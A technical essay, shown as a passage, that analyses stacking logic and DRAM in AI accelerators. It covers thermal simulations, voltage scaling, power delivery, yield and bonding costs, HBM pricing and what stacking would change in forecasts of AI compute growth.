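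Ray and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, simulated a processor modelled on Nvidia's A100 with HBM either beside it or stacked with it. Overheating reduced training performance by 1 to 2 percent in the flat version and by 10 to 18 percent in the stacked versions. The stacked versions were still faster overall, because the researchers assumed they had four times the memory bandwidth. The processor's power density was only 0.45 W/mm² (370 watts over 826 mm²), but the cooling was also weaker than the best available. A stronger cooler improved performance by up to 12.5 percent and removed nearly all the slowdown from overheating, while better filling material between the dies made no measurable difference.

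They also found that performance was up to 3.7 percent better with the processor on top, next to the cooler, than with the memory on top. But power enters the package from below, so all the current for a processor on top has to pass through the memory.

### Running more layers more slowly

Supporters of stacking propose to limit heat by running each layer more slowly as layers are added. Switching power is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, so if the voltage is lowered in proportion to the clock rate, power is proportional to the cube of the clock rate. At 79 percent of full speed, a layer then uses about half its full power, so two such layers use about as much power as one at full speed and do about 1.6 times the work.

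Together, n layers use the same power as one layer at full speed if each runs at 1/n^(1/3) of that speed. They then do n^(2/3) times as much work as the single layer. The last column below assumes instead that a fifth of the original power is leakage, which depends on voltage but not on the clock rate.

| Layers | Clock and voltage, no leakage | Work at the power of one layer | Work with 20% leakage |
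|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.52 | 2.23 |
| 8 | 50% | 4.00 | 3.11 |

The bigger problem is that voltage can't keep falling in proportion to clock speed. Transistors slow down sharply as the supply voltage nears their threshold voltage, and engineers can't lower the threshold because leakage would increase. In Huawei's folded phone chip, slowing the NPU's clock by 63 percent allowed only a 35 percent cut in voltage, from 0.85 to 0.55 V.

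Once the voltage can't be lowered further, each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, so a fixed power limit allows a fixed number of operations per second, however many layers share them. Using more layers at a lower speed can therefore increase throughput by at most the square of the ratio between the original voltage and the lowest usable voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V allows at most 2.4 times the throughput. If an accelerator already runs so close to the minimum that its voltage can fall by only 10 percent, it can reach at most 1.23 times.

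This energy saving comes from using twice as much silicon, which the owner has to buy whether or not the dies are stacked. Two dies side by side, each at 79 percent speed, also use as much power as one at full speed and do 1.59 times the work. They have twice the cooled surface of a stack, so where electricity is plentiful both can run at full speed and do twice the work of one. Stacking itself saves only space in the package and the energy saved by shorter wires.

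The argument works better for DRAM on logic. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic under stacked memory at a low clock rate and voltage because decode needs little arithmetic. During decode, the accelerator gives up operations it couldn't have supplied with data anyway, but the slower clock does reduce performance in prefill and training.

### imec's simulation of HBM on a GPU

At the 2025 IEDM, imec (2025), a chip research centre in Belgium, presented a thermal simulation of a GPU with four twelve-layer HBM stacks placed directly on top, under realistic AI training workloads. The peak temperature was 141.7 °C, far too hot for DRAM. With the same cooling but the memory beside the GPU, the peak was 69.1 °C, according to TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators*.

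The researchers then removed the base die of each HBM stack and merged DRAM dies so heat could pass through the memory more easily. They also slowed the GPU's clock and cooled the package from below as well as above. The lowest peak temperature they reached was 70.8 °C, nearly the same as in the flat design.

Most of the steps taken to lower the temperature had drawbacks. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures* reports that halving the clock rate lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C and slowed training by 28 percent. The 120 °C starting point suggests that changes to the memory had already removed about 20 degrees. Since training slowed by only 28 percent, the GPU must have spent well over half its time waiting for something other than arithmetic. Cooling from below is awkward because power and signals enter the package there.

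imec still considers the design promising because it could deliver more computation per unit of package area. Moving the memory on top frees the space around each GPU, so a package could hold four GPUs instead of one or two. This is a good argument where space in the package is scarce, but each GPU would run more slowly than a flat one with the same cooling.

### Standing the memory on its edge

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues, also at imec, simulated a different arrangement, in which the DRAM dies stand upright on the GPU like books on a shelf. Slabs of silicon, copper or diamond between the dies conduct heat. Heat can then travel from the GPU to the cooler along continuous material, without crossing a joint at every layer.

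| Memory on the GPU | Capacity | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Flat DRAM dies | 202 GB | 121.7 °C |
| Upright dies, 3 mm tall, silicon slabs | 202 GB | 103.4 °C |
| Upright dies, 5 mm tall, copper slabs | 337 GB | 100.2 °C |
| Upright dies, 5 mm tall, diamond slabs | 337 GB | 86.9 °C |
| Twice as many thinner upright dies, 5 mm tall, copper slabs | 674 GB | 118.7 °C |

The height of the memory had the largest effect on temperature, followed by the slab material. Building the memory from smaller dies, which are easier to manufacture, raised the diamond version's peak temperature from 86.9 to 91.5 °C because the plastic between the dies conducts heat poorly. An extra layer of memory controllers added about 4 °C to the densest copper version.

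Even the 3 mm version would have 58.8 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.7 times as much as Rubin. In simulated training of a model with 32 billion weights, the larger versions were hardly any faster, because arithmetic had become the limit. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the 3 mm version. However, it would still reach 103.4 °C with silicon slabs, which is above the temperature at which HBM has to refresh at four times the normal rate. It would need copper or diamond slabs, a slower clock or a better cooler.

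### When more bandwidth means less arithmetic

The best evidence that DRAM on logic can stay cool enough comes from a low-power design. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a simulator checked against a real test chip. The team includes researchers from Peking University and the chip companies UniIC and Houmo AI. The chip has four 800 mm² DRAM dies bonded to a 7 nm logic die of the same size. It delivers 16 TB/s of memory bandwidth, performs 253 trillion 16-bit operations per second and draws at most 242 watts, or 0.3 W/mm².

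To find out how much bandwidth such a chip should have, the researchers varied the number of memory channels, the independent paths between DRAM and logic, in each of its 16 cores. They cooled the chip with a liquid-cooled copper plate and, where necessary, slowed the clock or removed arithmetic units to keep it below 85 °C.

| Channels per core | Total bandwidth | Effect on arithmetic and temperature |
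|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 TB/s | 7 percent more arithmetic than with 16 channels |
| 16 | 16 TB/s | The design they chose |
| 32 | 32 TB/s | 84.9 °C, after cutting arithmetic by 30 percent |
| 64 | 64 TB/s | 110.2 °C, even with little arithmetic and a tenth of the clock rate |

Too much bandwidth reduces usable compute for two reasons. Each channel needs a controller, which takes up space on the logic die that arithmetic units could use. Moving data also produces heat, regardless of how fast the logic runs. At the 0.66 to 0.88 pJ per bit that Li and colleagues cite for bonded DRAM, moving 64 TB/s takes 340 to 450 watts, more than the whole test chip uses.

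The best balance depended on the model. Sixteen channels gave the fastest decode for models that use all their weights for every token. Thirty-two were better for mixture-of-experts models with small batches, because those models do less arithmetic per byte. In simulation, the chosen design was on average 2.53 times as fast at decode as Nvidia's H200 and 6.7 times as energy-efficient, although it has a quarter of the H200's arithmetic capacity. Li and colleagues didn't evaluate prefill, which that lower capacity would slow down.

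How well these limits apply to other chips depends on the cooling. The simulated cooling plate removes 0.01 W/mm² for each degree of difference between the surface and the coolant. With coolant at 40 °C, that allows only about 0.45 W/mm² before the surface reaches 85 °C, unless heat spreads beyond the edges of the die. Better coolers exist, so reaching 32 TB/s does not have to mean losing 30 percent of the arithmetic. The thermal model is also less certain than the performance model. The researchers measured how well each layer conducts heat, but their reported errors of under 9 percent are for speed, not temperature.

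Chips for use outside data centres have more thermal headroom. Li and colleagues also simulated a smaller design, with one DRAM die on 28 nm logic, and it stayed below 59 °C with only a simple heat spreader.

### Bringing the coolant into the silicon

Heat must cross a layer of paste or similar material, and often a metal lid, to reach a cold plate. Several companies are trying to remove these barriers by letting liquid flow through the silicon. Microsoft does this by etching tiny channels into the back of the chip (Bolgar, *AI chips are getting hotter*). Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) reports that in laboratory tests the channels removed heat up to three times as well as cold plates and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 percent.

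*EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft etched cooling channels into a working Nvidia GH200 and lowered the GPU's thermal resistance by 51 to 60 percent. Over six months, the company recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations and found no measurable erosion of the silicon. It is still testing how often whole clusters cooled this way would fail.

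TSMC etched small pillars into the backs of four logic dies and pumped 40 °C water between the pillars. This removed 5.3 kW from the test package, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 kW for a cold plate placed directly on the dies. SemiWiki gives the interposer's area as about 3,300 mm², and the heated logic covers roughly half of that, so the heat flux was about 3.2 W/mm². The package contained heaters instead of working processors, but it passed tests for leaks and moisture.

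All these tests used a single layer of logic. Halving the thermal resistance between the top layer and the coolant allows twice the heat flux at the same temperature, so this kind of cooling could allow a second full-power layer. It would help much less with a third or fourth, because each layer adds to the flux and the cooling doesn't lower the resistance of the joints inside the stack.

Engineers could cool a taller stack by running liquid between the layers. In *Two-phase Liquid Cooling of Vertically Stacked High-Power Chips*, Feng, Tang and colleagues at Singapore's research agency A*STAR stacked two 1 cm² test chips and pumped water through both. Heaters in the chips produced about 266 watts in total, or 2.7 W/mm² of footprint. The lower chip went above 100 °C, hot enough for the water to start boiling, while the upper one stayed cooler because water flowed past both of its sides. The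 lower chip's temperature would be too high for DRAM and above the limit that Ray and colleagues set for logic.

Running liquid between layers also removes much of the benefit of stacking them, because it limits the number of vertical connections. These connections can only pass through solid silicon, and the fins in the Singapore chips are 200 µm tall and 150 µm apart. With one connection per fin, there would be roughly 50 per mm², compared with 28,000 for hybrid bonding at a 6 µm pitch. Designers could fit several into each fin, but the density would still be far below what DRAM-on-logic or folded circuits need.

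### Helping heat through the stack

Thermal scaffolding helps heat move between layers without any liquid. In monolithic 3D chips, the insulation between layers blocks heat as well as current. In *N3XT 3D MOSAIC*, Mitra proposes replacing some of it with diamond, which insulates electrically but conducts heat about 500 times as well as today's material. The scaffold also includes metal columns that carry heat upward, and design software sets their positions.

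Engineers can already use metal columns alone to carry heat away, but the columns take up space that circuits could use. According to Mitra, they add 5 percent to the area of a chip with three layers of AI accelerators and 78 percent at twelve layers. In simulations, a many-layered chip with scaffolding, which combines the columns with diamond, needed 5.5 percent more area. The Stanford group has grown the diamond at 400 °C or less, which finished wiring can survive. In a test structure with small heaters, the scaffolding cut the temperature rise by a factor of ten.

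That is a large gain, but a heater a few dozen micrometres wide is much easier to cool than an 800 mm² processor because it has more cool silicon around it to absorb the heat. Diamond also has about twice the dielectric constant of the best insulation, which increases the capacitance of nearby wires and therefore the energy they use. Scaffolding only moves heat to the top of the stack, where a heat sink must remove it. Mitra's calculations assume a boiling heat sink that removes heat 100 times as well as the plate in Li and colleagues' simulation.

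Hybrid bonding, which manufacturers can already do, can give a smaller improvement. Ahmad and colleagues report Samsung's finding that it lowers the thermal resistance of an HBM stack by about 19 percent compared with soldered joints, and by 29 percent with four times as many copper pads. In a complete package with HBM beside the GPU, the lower resistance allowed only about 4 percent more power. The effect should be larger with HBM on top of the GPU, because all the GPU's heat would have to pass through the stack's joints.

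### Getting power into the stack

The power that a stack gives off as heat must first be supplied as electricity. At 0.8 V, a 1,000-watt layer needs 1,250 amperes, and two such layers need 2,500. In most stacks the current enters from below, so the lower die has to carry the upper die's share through its TSVs. The heat lost in a conductor is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the current through the same connections quadruples that heat. Designers can add more TSVs, but these take up area, as they do on the lower die of Huawei's chip.

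Running the layers more slowly increases the loss in the supply connections. Two layers at 79 percent of the full clock rate and voltage use the same 1,000 watts as one layer at full speed, but at 0.64 V that takes about 1,570 amperes, which raises the loss by nearly 60 percent.

Shorter paths for current reduce voltage drop. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that vertical connections (TSVs) through the silicon bridges between neighbouring dies reduce the voltage drop there by 68 to 80 percent, because current no longer has to go around the bridge. Backside power delivery similarly shortens the current's path to the transistors inside a die by moving the power wiring to the back of the silicon, which also leaves the front free for signals. Intel already uses backside power delivery in its 18A process, so it is much more mature than cooling inside a stack.

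Backside power delivery doesn't increase the heat flux a cooler can remove, and it can make hot spots worse. To reach the transistors from behind, the manufacturer has to remove nearly all the silicon under them, which would otherwise spread heat sideways. Thermal scaffolding is a better fit because its metal columns can carry power as well as heat.

### Which stacks heat permits now

AMD and Huawei already sell cache-on-logic chips. Only a small part of an SRAM switches in any clock cycle, so a cache layer adds little power. Huawei's phone chip also produces very little heat. If it uses about 10 watts, its 121 mm² footprint has a heat flux of 0.08 W/mm², a fifteenth of the 1.25 W/mm² in the accelerator example. Its success is therefore weak evidence that an accelerator can be folded. AMD's accelerators produce much more heat, and their hot compute dies sit on top, next to the cooler.

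DRAM on slow logic is also possible with ordinary liquid cooling, as long as the logic's power density stays near the 0.3 W/mm² of Li and colleagues' test chip. Such a stack suits decode, but a data centre would still need other accelerators for prefill and training. DRAM on a full-power GPU isn't practical yet. In imec's simulations, it needed a much slower clock, cooling from both sides or a different arrangement of the memory.

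Two stacked layers of full-power logic produce 2.5 W/mm² of heat, more than the best single-phase cold plate in Tom's Hardware's survey can remove. Running coolant through the silicon could probably make two such layers workable within a few years, since TSMC has already removed 3.2 W/mm² from a flat package. A third layer would raise the heat flux to 3.75 W/mm², which none of these tests reached. If Nvidia's Feynman stacks logic in 2028, its lower die will therefore probably hold mostly cache and input/output circuits.

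Once a stack produces as much heat as its cooler can remove, the number of operations it can perform per second on each square millimetre of its footprint is the heat flux divided by the energy per operation, regardless of the number of layers. Another layer of logic then increases throughput only if it lowers the energy per operation, through shorter wires or a lower voltage.

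## Does stacking make computation cheaper?

As transistors shrank, manufacturers could fit more of them on a wafer of about the same price. Stacking a second layer of logic takes another wafer's worth of silicon, and the manufacturer also has to thin the layers, bond them and test the result. Sceptics conclude that stacking makes chips denser without making transistors cheaper.

### A cost formula for stacks

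The cost of a working stack is roughly

(n × c + (n − 1) × b) / Y

where n is the number of layers, c the cost of making one die, b the cost of thinning, bonding and testing for each joint, and Y the stack yield, the share of finished stacks that work. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, use a more detailed version to compare designs made of several dies. They put processed silicon at 0.25 dollars per mm² for a 5 nm process, so an 800 mm² die costs 200 dollars. If a joint costs 20 dollars and 90 percent of stacks work, a two-layer stack costs (2 × 200 + 20)/0.9 = 467 dollars, or 233 per layer.

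Even if bonding were free and yield were perfect, each layer would still cost 200 dollars, so adding identical layers can't bring the cost per transistor below that of the flat die. Shrinking transistors halved that cost in the 1990s but no longer does. TSMC's N3 process gave about 15 percent more transistors per dollar, which lowers the cost per transistor by about 13 percent. The stack in this example raises it by 17 percent, so stacking is still more expensive than shrinking, but the gap is much smaller than it would have been in the 1990s.

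### How defects multiply

Low stack yield can raise the cost of computation more than any other term in the formula. In an example based on Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. An 800 mm² die has 5.84 times the area. If defects land at random with the same density, the chance that the larger die has none is 0.7^5.84, or about 12 percent.

A stack of two untested dies works only if both dies work, so its yield is 0.7² = 49 percent for the phone dies and 0.12², or 1 to 2 percent, for the large ones. At these yields, stacking untested dies is practical for phone chips but not for accelerators. According to Epoch AI, yield is also the likely reason Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 mm² in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950.

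But the example assumes that nobody tests the dies before bonding them. A manufacturer that tests them first can discard the bad ones without losing any good ones. If a die costs c to make and has yield y, and bonding costs nothing and never fails, each working layer costs c/yⁿ in an untested stack of n layers and c/y in a tested one. The table uses Epoch AI's defect density, and c in each row is the cost of making one die of that row's size.

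| Stack | Yield of each die | Yield of an untested stack | Cost per working layer, untested | Cost per working layer, tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dies of 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 2.0 c | 1.4 c |
| 4 dies of 137 mm² | 70% | 24% | 4.2 c | 1.4 c |
| 2 dies of 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 8.0 c | 2.8 c |
| 2 dies of 800 mm² | 12% | 1.6% | 64 c | 8.0 c |

With testing, the cost per layer no longer depends on the number of layers. The large dies are still expensive, at 8 times their manufacturing cost, but a flat accelerator with the same die would have that problem too.

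If a designer cuts an 800 mm² chip into two 400 mm² dies and stacks them without testing, the yield is 12 percent, the same as for the flat chip, because the total area of silicon is the same. Testing the dies before stacking reduces the silicon cost by about 65 percent. Epoch AI's yield figure is only 1 to 2 percent because its stack contains twice as much silicon as the largest flat die.

The example also assumes that a single defect ruins a die. An AI accelerator contains many copies of the same arithmetic unit, so its maker can switch off the faulty ones and still sell the chip. Suppose an 800 mm² die has 80 units of 8 mm² each. Only 75 of them need to work, which sacrifices 6 percent of the arithmetic capacity, but the other 160 mm² must be free of defects. At the same defect density, the yield rises from 12 to 65 percent, and an untested stack of two such dies yields 43 percent instead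 of 1.6 percent.

Defects also tend to cluster, so some dies have several, which leaves more dies with none. Graening and colleagues account for this with the yield formula (1 + D × A/α)^−α, where D is the defect density, A is the area where a defect does harm, and α is smaller when clustering is stronger. If α is 3 and the phone die still yields 70 percent, the 800 mm² die yields 19 percent.

### Which bonding methods allow testing

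Manufacturers can leave out bad dies if they stack with microbumps or with die-to-wafer bonding, which places finished dies one at a time. They can't do so with wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins good and bad dies alike, or with monolithic 3D, because the upper layer never exists as a separate die.

Bonding methods that allow chips to be tested before stacking, such as die-to-wafer bonding, are slower and less precise than wafer-to-wafer bonding. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that the research centre imec and the toolmaker EV Group showed a wafer-to-wafer pitch of 200 nm in May 2026, while the best die-to-wafer pitch at the same conference was 1 µm. In *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) recommend wafer-to-wafer bonding for identical layers with similar yields, such as memory, and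 die-to-wafer bonding for combining different kinds of chip. Several of them work for Besi, which makes die-to-wafer bonders, but their account of the trade-off agrees with the other sources.

Huawei bonds whole wafers to get the fine pitch that LogicFolding needs, so the untested column applies. At the same defect density, a stack of two 121 mm² dies, the size in the Kirin 9050 Pro, would have a yield of 53 percent, not counting stacks that spare circuits could save. An Ascend folded across two 400 mm² dies would have a yield of 12 percent. Huawei would then need either far fewer defects or enough spare units to work around them.

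At pitches below 10 µm, it is hard and expensive to test every connection with a probe. Sinha, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Stack up your chips* that designers need to build test circuits into each die instead.

Tests also miss some faults. If 70 percent of dies work and the test catches 95 percent of the bad ones, 71.5 percent pass, and about 98 percent of those work. Two-layer stacks built from the dies that pass would yield 96 percent, but sixteen-layer stacks would yield only 71 percent. With a test that catches half of the bad dies, sixteen layers would yield less than 5 percent. Graening and colleagues simulated a stack of sixteen 50 mm² dies, tested after each die was added so that the manufacturer never put a good die on a stack that had already failed. Under those conditions, thorough testing was more beneficial for the stack than for the same dies placed side by side.

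Testing the dies separately cannot predict whether the joint between them will work. Hybrid bonding needs extremely clean surfaces, because silicon is stiff and one small particle can hold the surfaces apart over a large area. With one harmful particle per 100 cm², the formula that Graening and colleagues use gives a yield of 99 percent for a 121 mm² joint and 93 percent for an 800 mm² joint. Woychik and colleagues describe other causes of failure, such as gaps near die edges and copper pads hollowed out by polishing. A die thinned to 50 µm or less can bend so that its centre touches first and pushes the air outwards, but bending also stretches the die and misaligns its pads.

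Spare connections can compensate for some faulty joints. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), a study of accelerators made from many small dies, estimates that packaging a 60-die design costs 1.62 times as much as packaging a single-die chip if 99 percent of the dies' connections bond properly, and 1.28 times as much if the share is closer to 100 percent. In both cases, the savings from using small dies exceed the added packaging cost, because silicon makes up most of the manufacturing cost.

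### Why 3D flash became cheaper with more layers

Optimists often point to 3D NAND, flash memory built in many layers. Its makers went from 24 layers in 2014 to more than 200, and added the layers to lower the cost of each bit.

The first proposals for 3D flash would not have achieved this because they built memory cells one layer at a time, and every layer added to the cost, according to Kioxia, a large flash maker. *Bit Cost Scalable Technology with Punch and Plug Process* describes a different method, which the company, then part of Toshiba, presented in 2007. The factory deposits the whole stack of plain films, punches holes through all of them at once and fills the holes to form the cells. This takes only a small number of critical lithography steps, and adding layers doesn't increase it. According to SemiWiki, three masks would in theory be enough for the whole memory array, though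 real products need more.

If the shared steps cost F per wafer and each additional film costs d, a wafer with n layers costs F + n × d, or F/n + d per layer. If F is 100 and d is 1, a layer costs 5.2 with 24 layers, 3.1 with 48, 2.0 with 96 and 1.5 with 192. Each doubling spreads the shared steps over more cells, but saves less as the cost per layer approaches d.

In stacked logic, the manufacturer pays F again for every layer, because each layer needs its own transistors, wiring and full set of masks. The cost per layer is therefore F plus the cost of bonding, and it doesn't fall as n grows. Its economics resemble those of the layer-by-layer flash that Kioxia gave up on. The CFET comes closer to the successful method because the factory makes both transistors of a pair in one process, although it has only two levels. Jones (2020) notes in *Economics in the 3D Era* that the CFET's structures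 largely align themselves, which reduces the number of EUV lithography steps.

Even in flash memory, the savings from stacking have been hard to sustain. According to SemiAnalysis, one etch can go through about 128 layers. For taller chips, the factory has to etch several blocks separately and stack them, which repeats some of the cost that the layers would otherwise share. Jones, whose company models chip costs, expected that the cost per bit might stop falling beyond about 400 layers. Kioxia's *The Layers Race* (2020) says that shrinking flat flash used to cut the cost per bit by 20 to 25 percent per generation and that adding layers cuts it by less. It also says that 3D flash takes five to six times as much capital investment. The flash precedent therefore supports the claim that stacking lowers cost when one expensive step serves many layers, which is narrower than what optimists claim.

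### HBM's price per gigabyte

HBM is a better precedent for accelerators, because its makers also finish the dies separately before joining them. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte and price per unit of bandwidth both rose about 35% between 2023 and 2025, which they attribute to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks from denser dies. For ordinary DDR memory, the price per gigabyte fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, and the price per unit of bandwidth fell 55%.

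These figures are prices rather than manufacturing costs, and scarcity would have raised the price of HBM even if it had been no harder to make. The HBM figures come from a 2024 Citi report, so those for 2025 are probably forecasts. All memory prices surged in 2026, though Ma and Patterson expect the prices of HBM and ordinary DRAM to keep diverging in the long term.

Micron said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that HBM3E takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). This figure doesn't depend on the market. The overhead comes from die design, packaging and more complex manufacturing. Stacking has therefore made memory more expensive per gigabyte, as the objection predicts. Accelerator makers buy it anyway because slower memory would leave their arithmetic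 units idle for longer.

### Why memory makers postponed hybrid bonding

The same makers have been reluctant to pay for hybrid bonding, a better way to join stacked chips. Samsung committed in May 2025 to using it in HBM4. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026, Jaesik Lee of SK hynix said the method would not be ready even for HBM4E and would arrive with HBM5 at the earliest. Samsung may postpone large-scale production to 2029 or 2030, according to Korean industry sources cited in TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026).

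The immediate reason for the delay is that JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the height limit for a stack from 720 µm in HBM3E to 775 µm in HBM4. Hybrid bonding would save height by eliminating the solder joints between dies, but the new limit leaves room for solder in stacks of 16 dies. The memory can't easily grow taller than 775 µm, because a standard logic wafer is also that thick and the cooler has to touch both. Even so, the industry is discussing a limit of 825 to 900 µm for stacks of 20 dies, which would postpone hybrid bonding again.

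Solder is also cheaper than hybrid bonding. SK hynix places all the dies of a stack and then joins them in a single heating step, so many layers share one step, much as they do in flash manufacturing. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that process control and cost could delay the switch to hybrid bonding past HBM5. *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) cites industry sources who think the near-term case for the switch has weakened but the long-term case remains. SK hynix hasn't given up on hybrid bonding and reportedly ordered a first production system in March 2026 for about $15 million.

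The delay makes it less likely that HBM will pay for the development of cheap hybrid bonding. It is weaker evidence about logic chips. AMD and Intel already sell processors with hybrid bonding because solder can't provide the connections those designs need, while HBM makers can still use solder, which is cheaper, and have chosen to do so.

### Smaller dies and older processes

Stacking can lower costs if the layers replace a large die instead of adding to it. Sinha and other researchers at the processor designer Arm compared ways to build a chip that would take up 500 mm² as a flat die on a mature 7 nm process.

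| Design | Saving compared with the flat 7 nm die |
|---|---|
| Flat die on a new 5 nm process | 13% |
| Stack of one 5 nm and one 7 nm die | 26% |
| Stack of two 7 nm dies | 32% |

Stacking two old dies costs less than moving to the new process on these figures. The saving depends on testing the dies before bonding, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and comes almost entirely from yield. With the 0.15 defects per cm² that they assume for 7 nm, a 500 mm² die yields 47 percent and a 250 mm² die yields 69 percent. This difference alone cuts the silicon cost by 31 percent, so the calculation allows little or nothing for the cost of bonding. Spare circuits would reduce the saving further, because they improve the yield of the large flat die more than that of the smaller stacked dies.

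Placing the small dies side by side would save as much silicon as stacking them. For an 800 mm² processor on a 3 nm process, Graening and colleagues found that the cheapest arrangement was nine 88 mm² dies next to each other. The case for stacking therefore has to rest on shorter connections or a smaller package.

Making some of the circuits with a cheaper process is a more durable saving, since it doesn't depend on poor yields. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026), a proposed design that stacks memory on two other dies, moves 51 mm² of interface circuits from a 7 nm die to a 45 nm one. In its cost model, a 7 nm wafer costs 9,346 dollars and a 45 nm wafer costs 2,000, so the cost of the silicon for these circuits falls from about 6.70 to 1.40 dollars. Because this saves 5.30 dollars, the design stops being cheaper once the additional bonding step costs more than about 5 dollars.

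An accelerator has more to gain because it has more area to move to an older process. Graening and colleagues put the cost of 3 nm silicon at 0.29 dollars per mm² and 12 nm silicon at 0.056. Moving 200 mm² of input/output circuits, which shrink little between processes, from 3 nm to 12 nm would save up to 47 dollars before accounting for yield. The saving on cache depends on which older process the designer chooses. An SRAM cell is the same size on TSMC's N5 as on N3E, but 5 nm silicon costs only 14 percent less per mm² than 3 nm. Silicon at 7 nm costs 55 percent less than 3 nm, though the cells are larger. The owner also pays for empty silicon if there aren't enough useful circuits to fill the lower die.

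### The cost of a finished task

The comparison so far has been between transistors, but a data centre's owner pays for completed computation, and raw logic silicon is a small part of that cost. Two 800 mm² dies on a 5 nm process cost $400 to make, or $800 if half fail. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, which has two dies of about that size, at roughly $40,000. Much of the difference is Nvidia's profit, but memory also costs far more than logic. At $15 per GB, which Epoch AI considers a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, the 141 GB in an H200 would cost about $2,100.

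An additional layer of logic could therefore lower the cost of computation even if its transistors cost more. Suppose it adds 1,600 dollars, or 4 percent, to the price of a B300, half for silicon and half for bonding and failures. If both layers run more slowly and use the same total power as one, they do perhaps 1.23 to 1.52 times the work, depending on how far the voltage can fall. The hardware cost per operation then drops by 15 to 32 percent. This holds only for work limited by arithmetic, such as training and prefill, and extra dies beside the first would give the same gain if the package had room for them. The estimate also assumes that wafers are available at their normal price. When they are scarce, the second layer uses silicon that could have gone into another accelerator.

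The gain from stacking DRAM on logic comes from keeping expensive arithmetic units busy. Ma and Patterson expect 3D stacking to improve performance relative to the total cost of owning a system, but they give no figure. The speeds that Mo and colleagues simulated for DeepStack allow a rough estimate. If stacking raised the price of an accelerator by 20 percent, the hardware cost per token would change as follows.

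| Work | Speed compared with the H200 | Hardware cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 request | Up to 2.79 times | At least 0.43 times |
| Decode, 1,024 requests | 1.30 to 1.48 times | 0.81 to 0.92 times |
| Prefill | About the same | About 1.20 times |

Electricity changes these results only a little. An accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt for four years uses about 35,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost 2,800 dollars at 8 cents each. Halving its power use would save 1,400 dollars on a 40,000-dollar device, although a data centre that can't get more power would value the saving more. The H200 is also an old baseline. If stacked memory adds 20 percent to the price, the accelerator has to be more than 1.2 times as fast as the best flat one on sale at the time to make computation cheaper. Decode may well speed up that much but prefill won't, so a company that runs the two on separate machines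 would buy stacked accelerators only for decode.

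## What would stacking change in forecasts of AI compute?

Most forecasts of AI compute add up the operations per second of all the AI chips in the world. Stacking would barely change that total, because a second layer of logic uses silicon that could have gone into another chip. Stacking would have more effect on how much useful work the chips do and how much electricity each operation takes, which most forecasts model only roughly.

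### How fast AI compute is growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at about sixfold, and there are weak signs of a further slowdown since 2024.

Growth like this comes from buyers adding units and from each unit delivering more performance. The unit can be a chip, a dollar or a watt. The table splits growth in all three ways for the leading AI supercomputers, whose performance also rose about 2.5-fold a year up to March 2025. The cost and power figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The number of chips comes from a summary of that study in the newsletter Superintelligence, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*.

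| Unit | Yearly growth in the number of units | Yearly growth in performance per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.6 times | About 1.6 times |
| Dollars of hardware | 1.9 times | About 1.3 times |
| Watts | 2.0 times | 1.34 times |

The factors in some rows don't multiply to exactly 2.5 because the study fitted a separate trend to each quantity. At least half of the growth in each row comes from buying more.

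Performance per dollar has since risen faster. For chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI measured growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, if total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, spending grows about 1.7-fold. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

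Average performance per dollar also depends on whose chips people buy. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's price includes Nvidia's profit. A shift from Nvidia to TPUs could therefore raise measured performance per dollar more than stacking would, even with no advance in chip technology.

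### Transistors, number formats and extra silicon

Performance per chip combines several kinds of progress, and comparing two Nvidia accelerators can separate them. The 2022 H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's figures imply that Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, performs about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly 18 times as many.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
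|---|---|
| 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit | 2.0 |
| Two large logic dies instead of one | 2.0 |
| More power per square millimetre | About 1.6 |
| More performance per watt, at equal bit length | About 2.8 |

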